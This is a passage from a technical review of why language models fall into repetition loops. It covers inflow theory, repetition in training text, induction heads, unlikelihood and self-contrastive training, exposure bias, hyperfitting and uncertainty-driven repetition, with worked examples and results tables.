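If an edit stops a loop, the loop depended on something the edit changed. But random changes also stop many loops, so this result alone doesn't show that the edited component was special. In Zhang and colleagues' test, half of the apparent success could have come from simply disturbing the model. Comparing an edit with random edits of the same size is therefore more informative than comparing it with the unedited model.

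Hiraoka and Inui switched off neurons only after a phrase had begun to repeat, so they tested whether loops continue once started. The Gemma 4 edits were active from the first token, so they could have prevented loops from starting, ended them early, or both. Counting loops in finished outputs can't separate these effects.

A component can also be necessary for a loop without being faulty. The late repetition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B helped the model recognise patterns in the examples it was given, and removing them reduced both the loops and that ability. The neurons may have been working as trained, but on text that the model should never have started repeating. Explaining why training produces such a strong tendency to copy requires looking at the training text.

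## Repetition in the training text

All text contains some repetition, because writers return to the same names, topics and phrases. Several researchers have argued that models loop because they learned from such text. But people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so the models can't simply be imitating loops. Researchers therefore have to explain how ordinary repetition in the training text leads to runaway repetition in the output. Early studies looked for the explanation in which words tend to follow which, and later studies examined what models learn to do from repeated words.

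### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attributed loops to words that are likely to follow many different words. They simplified a language model to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. If $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$, the inflow of word $j$ is

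$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i B_{ij}$$

A word's inflow differs from its frequency because rare preceding words count as much as common ones. "Of" has a high inflow partly because it is very likely after words such as "consists", "regardless" and "lack".

Suppose a language has only three words, and a text ends after any word with probability 0.1.

| Current word | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Text ends |
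|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each word has an inflow of 0.9, the sum of its column. The chance of returning to A after two words is 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.41. If B and C instead each lead to A with probability 0.7 and to each other with probability 0.2, the inflow of A rises to 1.4 and the chance of returning to it after two words to 0.63. The chance of taking the same route back twice in a row, as in A B A B A or A C A C A, rises from 8% to 20%.

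To measure how prone a whole chain is to looping, Fu and colleagues defined the average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, tr, adds up each word's chance of leading back to itself in $2k$ steps, enough to go around a loop of $k$ words twice. The quantity $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a word, which is 2 in the example. Raising the inflow of A increases $R$ from 0.91 to 1.03. $R$ can exceed 1, so it isn't a true probability, despite its name. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so $\zeta n$ is 1 and $R$ can become infinite.

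Fu and colleagues derived an upper limit on $R$ and showed that high inflow can raise this limit. A higher limit allows more repetition but does not guarantee it, so they did not prove that higher inflow always causes more repetition. In the three-word language, for example, if B and C had originally led to A with probability 0.3 and to each other with probability 0.6, raising the inflow of A from 0.6 to 0.9 would have lowered $R$ from 0.95 to 0.91. A would have become easier to return to, but B and C would have alternated less.

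The bigger problem is the Markov assumption. Fu and colleagues extended the theory to real language models by assuming that context changes each transition probability only by small, independent random amounts that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption. In the second version of the three-word language, the chance of going from A to B and back stays at 0.315 however many times it has just happened, whereas in a real model the corresponding chance rises with each repetition. High inflow might help explain why a text returns to a word, but it can't explain why the model then becomes increasingly likely to repeat what followed.

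A remedy based on the theory is to merge pairs of words into single tokens when the first word strongly predicts the second. "Involved in" becomes one token, for example, so "involved" no longer adds to the inflow of "in". On Wikipedia text, Fu and colleagues tuned several sampling methods to produce text about as predictable as human writing. With merging, 15.6% of n-grams were duplicates, compared with 19.5% for top-p sampling at 0.9. In translation, mild merging lowered the share of duplicates from 3.3% to 2.8% with almost no loss of quality, while aggressive merging halved the share but lowered quality somewhat.

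The human ratings were less informative. Raters scored the merged model's output 3.40 for repetition and greedy output 3.34, although nearly three quarters of the n-grams in greedy output were duplicates. Later evidence also casts doubt on the inflow explanation. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that the tokens on which models most often got stuck rarely had higher inflow than other tokens of similar frequency.

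### Training on more repetitive text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of repetition more directly in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, by varying the amount of it in the training text and examining the output. They used five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal documents, medical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted the passages in each collection by the share of duplicate word pairs, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each part.

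Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output under greedy decoding. The share of duplicate pairs in the output was more than ten times the share in the training text.

Amplification varied between collections, and models trained on equally repetitive text from different fields repeated themselves to different degrees. Sorting passages by repetition also sorts them by any traits that correlate with repetition. A list of match results probably has more repeated pairs than a biography, but it also has a more rigid structure and more predictable wording. The correlation alone can't show which of these differences caused the looping.

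### Hiding repeated words during training

To test the cause more directly, Li and colleagues kept the full training text but hid some of its repetition from the model. Their method, repetition dropout, finds every pair of tokens that occurs more than once in a passage. It then blocks attention to all occurrences of each pair with probability 0.6, choosing again in each layer. The model still has to predict the repeated words, but it can rely less on having seen them earlier. In a control experiment, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

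The table shows the share of duplicate four-grams when the models continued 32-token prompts for 128 tokens under greedy decoding.

| Training text | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Repetition dropout | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.6% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Legal documents | 42.2% | 27.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Web pages | 67.9% | 52.3% | 11.1% | 0.6% |

Repetition dropout removed more than 80% of the duplicates in every collection. Random dropout removed less than 35%, so hiding repeated words reduced duplication far more than hiding the same amount of text at random. Repetition dropout also worked when fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia, reducing the share of duplicates from 45.8% to 3.7%.

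However, repetition dropout made the models worse at predicting real text. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 22.0 to 28.3, while random dropout raised it only to 23.5. Some of the repetition that the method hides is therefore useful for prediction. For example, once an article about lobsters mentions *Homarus gammarus*, the name is much more likely to appear again.

Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated pairs from Wikipedia. About half were grammatical, a quarter were closely related to the topic, and a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably reduced an ordinary GPT-2's confidence in the topic words but hardly affected the other two kinds. Apparently, the model had learned phrases like "pair of" in training and used the earlier text mainly to predict words specific to the article.

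### Can repetition in the data explain the other causes?

Li and colleagues argued that three competing explanations (high inflow, the training objective and self-reinforcement) reduce to their own. Researchers had proposed a remedy based on each explanation, and each remedy had reduced looping. Li and colleagues suspected that the remedies worked because they all happened to penalise repetition in the training text.

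For inflow, the researchers compared the effects of merging three sets of pairs: all high-inflow pairs, only those that recurred within a passage, and a random selection of high-inflow pairs as large as the recurring set. For the training objective, they used ScaleGrad, a method from *Straight to the Gradient* that adjusts training to favour words not yet in the context. It belongs to the same family as unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of earlier words. They applied ScaleGrad to all earlier words, then only to repeated ones, then to a random selection of the same size as the repeated set. All the models in the table were trained on Wikipedia text.

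| Method | Share of training words affected | Duplicate four-grams in output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 32.6% |
| Merging all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Merging repeated high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| Merging random high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 37.6% |
| ScaleGrad, all earlier words | 100% | 4.4% |
| ScaleGrad, repeated words | 19.0% | 6.9% |
| ScaleGrad, random words | 19.0% | 10.9% |

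The inflow result supports their argument. Merging the repeated pairs worked as well as merging all the high-inflow pairs, while merging random pairs made the output more repetitive. But no merging method changed the result by more than about six percentage points, and Li and colleagues listed only one random seed for training, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The ScaleGrad result supports this explanation less strongly than claimed. Applying the method to random words removed two thirds of the duplicates, compared with 79% for repeated words and 86% for all earlier words. Targeting repeated words helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it, so changing the training objective seems to reduce looping by itself.

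Their argument about self-reinforcement is mostly interpretation. They noted that topic words in real articles were generally more probable on their second appearance, and that models trained with repetition dropout did not fall into endless loops in sample outputs. They did not repeat Xu and colleagues' test with pasted copies of a sentence. Even if self-reinforcement comes from the training text, it would still be what keeps a loop going once it has started.

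### Larger models and instruction tuning in 2023

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether larger models and training on instructions had largely solved the problem of repetition, as many people then thought. In Meta's OPT family, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but fell little beyond that size. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

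They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different sets of instructions and answers, and had it continue Wikipedia passages. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of word pairs in its output were duplicates. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which 5.5% of pairs were duplicates, lowered this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on Wikipedia text rewritten as instructions, with 10.3% duplicates, raised it to 54.1%. A mixture of the two datasets gave 41.6%.

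So the instruction format alone did not prevent repetition. But Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in more than its repetition rate. For example, its answers are usually short, and a model that learns to stop early has fewer chances to loop. These results also predate reasoning models, in which Pipis and colleagues found severe looping again.

### Does the training text teach a general copying skill?

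Repetition dropout leaves the words in the training text unchanged but makes attending to an earlier phrase less useful. A model trained this way might therefore never become good at copying. If so, the experiment changed the model's ability to copy as well as the repetition it trained on, and the training text and the copying heads would be two stages of one explanation.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found evidence that repeated word pairs build this skill. They selected training passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. Induction heads became stronger as the share rose, and none formed when it was only 30%.

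They then trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text in which they controlled two properties. Frequency was how often a token A appeared again after an earlier A B, and reliability was how often B followed that repeated A. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the second "Mrs" counts towards frequency, and a "Dursley" right after it counts towards reliability.

Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads needed repetition to be both frequent enough and reliable enough, but reliability mattered more. The heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although both texts had the same number of completed repetitions. This makes sense because copying what came next last time is worth learning only if it is often right. By their main measure, repetition was not sufficient, since the heads did not form in text where each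 word was independent of the one before, however often pairs recurred.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the signal for copying when training a one-billion-parameter model. They left a token's prediction out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, whenever the token completed a pair that had already appeared in the context. This excluded about 32% of the tokens. The model could still attend to all of the text, but copying correctly did not lower the loss.

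After 5,000 training steps, the model trained without the copying signal correctly predicted the next token in repeating sequences of random tokens 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely reduced accuracy, to 93.5%. The model trained without the copying signal also developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and copied less in the text it generated.

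The loss of skill was fairly specific. By the end of training, the model averaged 22.1% correct, against 15.1% for the ordinary model, on tasks where it had to infer an answer that wasn't in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other examples.

This experiment doesn't settle what repetition dropout does, because the two methods differ. Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for every correct copy but kept the penalty for copying when something else came next, so their training discouraged repetition. With repetition dropout, the model is still rewarded for predicting a repeated word but has less help from the earlier text. Both methods make copying less useful, however, so repetition dropout very probably weakens the copying skill too. Li and colleagues could have checked this by giving their models the same test with random tokens.

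A general copying skill would also explain why self-reinforcement occurs even in random strings of tokens, which could not have been repeated in the training text.

### Duplicated documents have a different effect

Training collections also contain duplicate documents, such as a web page or article that may appear many times. The copies usually occur at different points in training, so an earlier copy is not in the model's context when it processes the next one. The model can predict later copies better by memorising the document, but it can't copy them from its context.

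Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them new and the rest from a small set of repeated text. The models performed worst when that text was repeated an intermediate number of times. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size.

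They suggested that this happens because memorising the repeated text pays off during training. Suppose the large model would have an average loss of 2.0 on new text, and one half its size a loss of 2.2. If the large model uses so much of its capacity on memorising that it does no better than the smaller one on new text, but predicts the repeated tenth perfectly, its average loss is

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

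That is slightly better than 2.0, even though the model has become much worse at everything else. With few repeats, there is too much text to memorise, and with very many, the repeated set is so small that memorising it takes little capacity.

In the preprint *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern with newer training methods. They also devoted 10% of training to repeated documents and varied how many times each one appeared. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when each repeated document appeared around 155 times. Its loss on new text then matched that of a model trained without repeats using about two thirds of the computation.

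Hernandez and colleagues found that training on repeated text made models worse at copying, contrary to what one might expect. They gave the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row and measured how well they predicted it. With 3% of training devoted to repeated text and the most damaging number of repeats, models copied only as well as ordinary models up to three times smaller, while their general performance matched models only 1.15 times smaller. These models also had weaker induction heads. Models usually predict a paragraph better as it recurs, but a two-layer model with half its training devoted to repeated text did not improve.

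Repeated phrases within a document therefore encourage copying, while repeated documents can weaken it. A single figure for repetition in a training set would not distinguish the two. Deduplication, which removes extra copies of documents, is also not an obvious cure for loops, because it leaves the repetition within each document and could even strengthen copying. Neither Hernandez and colleagues nor Chudnovsky and colleagues measured loops in generated text, but Vera Zúñiga found that a Pythia model trained on deduplicated text got stuck on the newline token about as often as its ordinary counterpart.

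## The training objective as a cause

Welleck and colleagues argue that maximum-likelihood training is a primary cause of repetition. This objective scores only the model's predictions of the next token in human-written text, so it does not directly discourage bad continuations of the model's own output.

### What the likelihood loss leaves open

At each position, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "the dog barked and the cat", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 whether the model spreads the other 0.8 thinly over hundreds of new words or puts 0.5 of it on "dog". But greedy decoding would write "cat" in the first case and repeat "dog" in the second.

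Training indirectly lowers the probability of a wrong token such as "dog", because probabilities must add up to 1. Each update lowers a wrong token's logit in proportion to the probability the model gives it. This only happens in contexts that occur in the training text. Since people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, the model gets hardly any correction for what it would write after a repeated sentence.

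This doesn't mean that the objective itself favours repetition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, point out that the average loss on a whole text $W$ can be split into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P_D}\left[-\log P_\theta(W)\right] = H(P_D) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

Here $P_D$ is the distribution of human text and $P_\theta$ is the model's. The entropy $H(P_D)$ doesn't depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a model minimised the loss perfectly, text sampled from its full distribution would therefore loop no more often than human text does.

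Real models don't reach the minimum of the training loss, and looping can have very little effect on that loss. Suppose 10% of a model's random samples are useless because they loop in ways that no person would write, but the model is otherwise perfect. It gives every human text 0.9 times the correct probability, which adds $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105, to the loss for the whole text. Over 200 tokens, that raises perplexity by only about 0.05%, which would be easy to miss.

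### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues' remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted tokens. The token-level version uses the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the context, except the correct next token. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

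In the example above, suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.5 and the other earlier words have almost none. With $\alpha = 1$, the added term is $-\log(1 - 0.5)$, or 0.69. If the probability of "dog" falls to 0.1 and new words other than "cat" take up the difference, the added term falls to 0.11, while the likelihood term stays at 1.61. The new loss is therefore lower in the second case, while the ordinary loss is the same in both.

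The penalty also makes each update stronger. Before scaling by the learning rate, ordinary training would raise the logit of "cat" by 0.8 and lower that of "dog" by 0.5. With the penalty, it would raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1.

The token-level loss still uses only human-written contexts. In the sequence-level version, the model is given 50 tokens of real text and generates 100 more by greedy decoding. The loss adds $-\log(1 - p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}))$ for every token in the model's continuation that belongs to a repeated n-gram. A repeated token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, while one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6, so the penalty is largest where self-reinforcement has pushed the probability highest.

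Welleck and colleagues used the sequence-level loss only during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model for 1,500 updates, about half with the sequence-level loss and the rest with the loss from its earlier training. The table gives the results on Wikipedia text.

| Training | Duplicate four-grams, greedy | Duplicate four-grams, beam search | Top choice found in recent text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
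| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 62.7% | 25.6 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 57.7% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 60.9% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 55.9% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 48.7% | |

Fine-tuning the medium-sized GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty lowered the share of duplicate four-grams in its output from 50.6% to 4.2%. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these models, so it is a poor measure of how much a model repeats itself.

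The sequence-level penalty removed more than two thirds of the duplicates under greedy decoding, but it barely changed the model's top choices on human text. Most of its effect was therefore specific to text the model wrote itself. The duplicate count makes this method look better than it is, because the penalty directly targets repeated n-grams.

Human ratings are a more independent test. With beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. When the original model used top-p sampling instead, they preferred the new model in only 59% of comparisons, and the preference was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers, making the same comparison, preferred the new model 83% of the time.

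### A remedy can work without removing the cause

The reduction in repetition, which Welleck and colleagues took as evidence that the likelihood objective was at fault, could also occur if the repetition had another cause. Suppose copying heads give a loop token a logit 3 higher than that of its nearest rival. Training that lowers the loop token's logit by 4 ends the loop, even if the copying heads are as strong as before. The same training would also work if the lead came from somewhere else.

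Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, so it should reduce loops whatever their cause. Its success shows that a different objective can prevent much of the repetition, but not that the original objective caused it. DITTO and repetition dropout also reduced looping, although they were designed to address different causes. Li and colleagues counted the success of repetition penalties as evidence for their own explanation.

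Identifying the cause requires other evidence, such as how repetition changes during training or what happens to it when the objective stays the same.

### What models learn first

*Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) suggests that models repeat themselves because they learn simple repetitive patterns before more complicated ones. It bases this on earlier findings that neural networks learn the smooth, simple parts of a function before its finer details.

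To test it, they trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch for 100 epochs on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each. They chose such a small dataset so that they could watch the model fit it completely. At regular points in training, they recorded how often the model's top-ranked token had already appeared in the context.

At first, about 90% of the model's top choices were repeats, both on real text and on its own output. Accuracy then improved faster at positions where the correct token was a repeat, while the model only gradually learned to predict new tokens where the correct token was new.

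Loss on unseen text was lowest around step 1,500, when training would normally stop to avoid overfitting. At that point the model still predicted far more repeats than real text contained, and one sample degenerated into repeating "the building". By step 6,000 the samples no longer looped, but they were incoherent. One began with a male actor and then called him "she".

The high initial figure could reflect a bias toward common tokens rather than copying. In the sample from step 100, the model mostly repeated an end-of-sequence marker, one of the most common tokens in the data. The later difference in accuracy is better evidence that repeated tokens are easier to learn.

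### Training against an early checkpoint

If repetition is left over from early learning, a model could use its own early version as an example of what to avoid. Guan and Huang's method, self-contrastive training, does this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for one pass through the data and froze a copy. They then continued training a second copy while calculating the loss from the combined logits

$$u = u_{\text{new}} + w\,u_{\text{early}}$$

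where $w$ is 4 if the correct token is new but the early copy's top choice is a repeat, and 0 otherwise.

If the early copy gives "dog" a logit of 3 and the correct word, "cat", a logit of 2, multiplying those logits by 4 gives "dog" a lead of 4. The new model must give "cat" a lead of 4 to make the two words equally likely when the logits are combined. With that lead, the new model favours "cat" over "dog" by about 55 to 1 when it generates text without the early copy.

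The table shows the share of generated tokens that had already appeared in the previous 32 tokens, under greedy decoding.

| Training | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 70% | 87% |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 62% | 82% |
| ScaleGrad | 51% | 70% |
| Self-contrastive | 39% | 54% |
| Human text | 28% | 26% |

The method worked better than the other two token-level penalties, but it didn't eliminate loops. On Wikipedia, 62% of generated tokens had appeared in the previous 128, compared with 46% in human text. The comparison used only one training run per method. Because the extra term directly penalises unwanted repeats, its success is ambiguous in the same way as that of unlikelihood training. Guan and Huang acknowledge that the early preference for repetition could come from the objective, the transformer architecture or autoregressive generation.

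### The same objective on different text

Guan and Huang also ran an experiment that is more informative about the objective because it left the objective unchanged. In GPT-2, tokens more than about 50 positions back hardly helped the model predict new tokens, but text up to about 160 positions back helped it predict repeats. This difference led them to suspect that models fall into sentence loops because the only patterns models learn over long distances are repetitive ones.

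They trained three models from scratch, each on 20,000 examples. The first set contained ordinary Wikipedia text, and the second contained groups of 30 unrelated sentences. The third also contained unrelated sentences, but any five neighbouring sentences shared at most one token, usually the full stop.

| Training text | Outputs ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Ordinary articles | 60.4% |
| Unrelated sentences | 96.0% |
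| Unrelated sentences with almost no shared tokens | 1.7% |

All three models used maximum-likelihood training and greedy decoding, yet their loop rates ranged from near zero to near 100%. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model loops. The model trained on sentences with almost no shared tokens was also the only one that showed no self-reinforcement, which supports the idea that self-reinforcement comes from repetition in the training text.

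The third model was still repetitive. In one sample, it repeated a sentence about an iTunes Store release many times, mixed in with a few other sentences. The loop count excludes most of this repetition because the order of the sentences kept changing.

### Exposure bias

The most common theoretical objection to maximum-likelihood training is exposure bias, the claim that models fail because they never train on their own mistakes. An early mistake creates a context unlike anything in the training text, which leads to further mistakes. Researchers first described the problem in 1989 in a self-driving vehicle, which was trained only on good driving and so hadn't learned to return to the road after drifting off it.

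How much this matters depends on whether a model can recover from a mistake. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake. If the model always recovers immediately, a 100-token text contains one bad token on average. If every token after a mistake is also bad, the average is 37.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for signs that exposure bias causes loops in GPT-2. They reasoned that if it did, the text before a loop should contain mistakes, and those mistakes should put the network into internal states that real text doesn't produce. Greedy continuations of 50-token prompts looped about 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% under the sampling methods they tried.

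Researchers cut off 50 generated continuations before the repeated phrase first appeared and compared them with the original text without knowing which was which. They identified the generated text correctly in 78% of cases, and in 92% when they included the first occurrence of the phrase. A masked language model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, also gave the generated text a lower score for naturalness than the original.

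GPT-2's internal states were studied by counting how many vectors from real text lay within a fixed distance of each vector from generated text. Under greedy decoding, the count fell quickly as the text continued, dropping below the level for real text about ten tokens before the first copy of the looping phrase ended. Under random sampling, the count fell only slightly.

Chiang and Chen concluded that exposure bias is probably a partial cause of loops, but both signs could appear without it. Greedy decoding produces unnaturally predictable text even from a perfect model, so people could still tell it from human writing. Sampled text from GPT-2 contains many obvious mistakes, such as the invented words in the passage about stranded whales, yet it rarely loops, so mistakes in general don't seem to be enough to cause looping.

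The kind of mistake a model makes may affect whether it starts to loop. Chiang and Chen placed a single copy of a sentence after five sentences from an unrelated article and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation matched it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences taken from GPT-2's own loops scored 0.45, while the opening sentences of real articles scored 0.15. With three copies, the scores were 0.89 and 0.49. Some sentences are therefore much more likely than others to start a loop, even before they have been repeated.

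### Recovering from a bad context

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, a later version of He and colleagues' paper, measured how much a model's own text harms what it writes next. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 100 tokens written either by a person or by the model. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. If errors build up, the model should write better after human text than after its own, and the difference should grow as the context gets longer.

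Giving the model human-written context instead of its own text improved most automatic scores by 1% or less, and the benefit grew little, if at all, with context length. With 60 tokens of context, people rated the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 after human text and 3.59 after the model's text.

The model could even recover from badly damaged text. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of an article about an Australian air force officer, the context ended with "Air Marshal against West April July". The model continued with a fluent sentence about a wing commander replacing him in October 1942. Shuffling the context lowered one automatic score by 6% to 11% for the text immediately after it, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more.

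These experiments used random sampling, mostly from the full distribution, so they tested conditions in which loops are rare. They don't contradict Chiang and Chen, who found a large drift only under greedy decoding. A model that usually recovers when it samples may still be unable to leave a loop when it always takes the most probable token. He and colleagues also note that their test doesn't measure overall quality. A model that ignored context would pass it, because no mistake could affect its next token.

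*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) used a formal definition from imitation learning and concluded that errors accumulate in models trained only on human-written contexts. It also criticised earlier work on remedies for reporting better results without showing that reduced exposure bias had caused them.

Guan and Huang instead object that models predict too many repeats even after human-written text, before they have made any mistakes of their own. Exposure bias can't explain that excess, though it could make the excess worse once the model starts generating text.

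### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a result that is difficult to reconcile with the simplest claims about the objective. They took pretrained models and continued ordinary next-token training on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, going through the passages 20 times, until the training loss was almost zero. Training like this normally produces a model that memorises its data and does badly on everything else.

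Each model then received the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and generated 224 more tokens for each text by greedy decoding. The table shows the share of distinct tokens among the last 96, and how often people rated the continuation at least as good as the original text.

| Model | Distinct tokens, before | After | Rated at least as good, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
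| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 17.0% | 60.0% | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 32.2% | 60.5% | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 34.5% | 62.6% | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 50.6% | 61.6% | 34.4% | 52.4% |

Human text had 73.8% distinct tokens, compared with 57.0% for the original 8B Llama model using top-p sampling. The hyperfitted model was less repetitive than the original model with sampling, even though it generated text without any randomness.

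The models rarely copied the fiction. Fewer than 2% of their outputs shared more than 10 consecutive tokens with it, and blocking such passages hardly changed the results. In a separate test, training TinyLlama on as few as 16 passages kept its share of distinct tokens above 50%.

However, the models became much worse at predicting real text. The 8B Llama model's perplexity on the test texts rose from 13.1 to 103 because it put an average of 74% of the probability on its top choice, up from 48%. In one example, the model gave "Manchester" almost no probability but then predicted "United" with 93% confidence.

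Hyperfitting must have changed which tokens ranked first, because greater confidence alone can't explain the improvement. Lowering the temperature also concentrates the probability, but it leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, so greedy decoding would produce the same loops. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that reaching a very low loss teaches a model to rank good tokens at the top, and that this carries over to new text, but they haven't established why it would.

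### What hyperfitting implies about the objective and the data

Hyperfitting reduced repetition using the same loss that Welleck and colleagues criticised, so this loss doesn't inevitably lead to loops. Their more specific criticism, that the loss does too little to correct the ranking of the most likely tokens, still holds. A repeated token can easily outrank a correct token that has a probability of 0.2, but if training raises the correct token's probability to 0.99, no other token can have more than 0.01. The amount of probability that training leaves for other tokens may therefore matter more than the loss's formula.

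The result also weakens the case for exposure bias as a complete explanation. The hyperfitted models never trained on their own output either, but they repeated themselves far less over 224 tokens.

Carlsson and colleagues also argue that repetition in natural-language training text can't be the cause of repetitive output. They hyperfitted ImageGPT, a transformer that generates small images piece by piece, on 2,000 pictures. Under greedy decoding, the original model produced repetitive patterns, and the hyperfitted one produced more recognisable objects. But images contain a lot of repetition too, such as stretches of sky or grass. The experiment therefore counts against explanations specific to language, though models could still be learning to repeat from repetitive data.

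The text experiments by Carlsson and colleagues don't settle this either, because they varied the type, order and number of passages but not how repetitive the passages were. The choice of data did affect quality considerably. The 8B Llama model matched or beat the original text in 66% of comparisons after hyperfitting on news, against 41% after fiction. Hyperfitting one model on highly repetitive passages and another on passages with little repetition would be a more direct test.

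Hyperfitting made the models' probabilities less accurate while reducing repetition, so a larger learning error doesn't necessarily mean more looping. If learning errors cause loops in reasoning models, as Pipis and colleagues argue, the effect must depend on which tokens the errors make more likely.

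## Loops that come from uncertainty and imperfect learning

A language model has to produce a next token even when it has learned nothing useful about how the text should continue. Repeating something from the context is then an easy choice because those words already fit. On this view, loops begin when a model lacks a fact or can't find the next step of an argument. Pipis and colleagues give a more exact version, in which imperfect learning leaves an earlier step more probable than any single new one.

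### Asking for more facts than exist

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts designed to make them uncertain. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 short answers each, then asked models for 25 answers to each question. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Other prompts asked for comics by invented artists or biographies of little-known people. They counted each item in the output as correct, invented or repeated, and used greedy decoding in most tests.

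Small models mostly repeated items, while larger ones made up more answers. For the invented artists, made-up answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. The same shift occurred during training. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself, and with more training it gave more correct answers and more made-up ones. Instruction tuning also tended to replace repeated items with made-up ones, although the tuned version of Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject instead.

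Raising the temperature in Pythia-12B reduced repetition but led to more invented facts and fewer correct answers. Ivgi and colleagues warn that this can be worse for users, because an invented fact is harder to notice than a loop.

As the Pythia models grew, the average number of repeated items in their lists fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The test partly forces this trade-off, because fewer repeats in a list of fixed length leave more room for other items. But the trade-off also appeared when the prompt didn't say how many items to give.

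Within a single answer, models also usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Some of this order is unavoidable, since an item can only be a repeat if it has appeared before. If a model drew each name at random from the same ten, the tenth name would be a repeat 61% of the time and the 25th 92% of the time. The move from correct items to invented ones is better evidence that a model was running out of knowledge, because the scoring doesn't force that order.

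Lists may also encourage loops for other reasons, since Chen and Wang found more looping in structured output than in prose. Missing knowledge still seems to matter, because Ivgi and colleagues saw the same shift from repetition to invented facts in biographies of very obscure people. They also described a middle stage, degenerate text, in which a model rephrases earlier statements or repeatedly fills in one pattern. In the biographies, the share of distinct tokens fell steadily as the text grew longer, so the models seemed to become repetitive gradually.

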